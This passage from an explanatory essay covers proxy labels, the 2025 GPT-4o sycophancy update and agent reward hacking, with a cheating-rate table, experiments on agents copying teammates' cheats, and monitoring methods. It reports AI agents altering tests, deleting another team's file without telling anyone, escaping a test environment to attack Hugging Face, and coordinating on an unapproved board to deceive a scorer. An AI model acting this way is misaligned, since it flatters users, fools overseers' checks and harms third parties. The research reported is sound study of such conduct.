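In both medical studies, replacing the label made Black patients' needs more visible, but only the hospital program switched to a more clinical label, replacing spending with a measure of health. The knee network improved on the clinical standard by using patients' subjective reports, which many doctors would trust less than an X-ray grade. The grade was a proxy for the damage that causes pain and recorded only some of it, so it could miss damage even if the radiologists read the X-ray correctly.

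The cause is less certain here than in the hospital study. Because the image was the network's only input, the result is good evidence that X-rays contain information about pain that the grades miss. But it is unclear which features of the knee the network used, or whether they cause the pain. Other researchers have since found that networks can often recognise a patient's race from medical images, so a network trained to predict pain might work partly by recognising Black patients and predicting more pain for them. More than half of the gap also remained unexplained.

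The choice affects treatment, since surgeons consider the severity grade when they decide who should have a knee replacement. Patients whose damage the grade misses may therefore get painkillers when an operation would help them more.

### A chatbot update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it praised bad ideas and endorsed their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

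OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often identifies a real fault. But OpenAI said that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

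Before release, OpenAI's update scored well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on the opinions of the users being flattered.

The fault was a grader that the model could exploit. OpenAI, which had access to the training records, named the ratings as a likely cause, and experiments on flattery make that explanation plausible.

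The evidence is still much weaker than in the hospital case. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how it used newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and it said that memory could sometimes make the flattery worse. It has not published a comparison between the withdrawn model and one that differs only in the user ratings, so its account is best read as an informed diagnosis by the people responsible. Withdrawing the update removed the flattering model, which shows that something in the update was to blame but not which part.

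### How often agents cheat

Many current models work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. An agent can cheat by satisfying a check without doing the job, for instance by altering the test meant to judge its program. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 software environments and that the company repeated each variant five times.

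| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With so few runs, the order near the top is uncertain. Faisal gives the 95 per cent range for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which probably includes several of its neighbours' scores. But chance cannot explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for models to learn them in training. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

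The large differences between models from the same company suggest that something developers control has a strong effect on cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. But a new model usually differs from the previous one in training text, demonstrations, graders and size all at once, so the table is not a reliable ranking of the developers' reward systems. A low score could mean that the graders were hard to fool, that the developer trained the model specifically not to cheat, or that the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

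The measure also covers several kinds of misconduct. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report this. The agent may have learned to do that from a reward for freeing space, but it may also have been careless or failed to understand that the other team mattered. An agent rewriting its own test is clearer evidence that it learned to satisfy graders.

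#### What agents see others do

Cheating also depends on an agent's situation, even when its training stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and Vaid varied its contents. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated. When the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

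The effect lasted beyond the first task. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem and an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those next to a cheating agent also cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

These differences are nearly as large as the spread in Gray Swan's table. They look more like the result of imitation than of pursuing a score, because agents copied cheats that had been rejected and earned nothing. A language model could behave this way by continuing in the style of the preceding text, even if no grader in its training was faulty. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and a company that runs many agents together may see far more cheating than tests of single agents would predict.

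In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The incident alone doesn't show which behavior the agents had learned in training and which they picked up from one another.

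#### Deciding whether a run was a cheat

Every cheating rate also depends on labels, because a person or program has to decide which runs count as cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the permitted scope of the task. AISI uses a language model to monitor each agent's reasoning and actions, and tested it on cheats that people had found by hand. The monitor still misses some cheats, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every successful cheat that its software found in old test records. This review removes false positives, but it can't find cheats that the software missed.

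*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids part of this problem by planting a known loophole in each task. An agent that uses the loophole leaves a detectable trace, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour. However, the benchmark counts only uses of the planted loopholes, so an agent that invents a new one can escape notice.

Agents' written reasoning offers some evidence about why they cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby files. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the models explicitly justified their cheating in 72 per cent of the cheating episodes, and Thaman suggests that models often treat an exploit as a legitimate solution. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against the development of superhuman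 AI, adds that agents sometimes reason openly about fooling the grader. Either attitude could come from rewards for passing tests or from imitating programmers who take shortcuts and explain them.

An exploitable grader is the most likely cause of much of this cheating, because controlled experiments have produced the same behaviour by rewarding models for passing faulty checks. This is still an inference for the models in Gray Swan's table. To establish it, a developer would have to train two copies of one model with different graders and run both through the same scenarios.

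Reports from ordinary use are more varied. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents, sorted into categories by a language model. Of these, 1,566 concern agents doing more than the user asked, 217 (6 per cent) concern reward hacking, and 45 concern tampering with tests. These counts don't measure how often agents misbehave overall. They may also understate cheating, since a user fooled by a faked passing test has no reason to complain.
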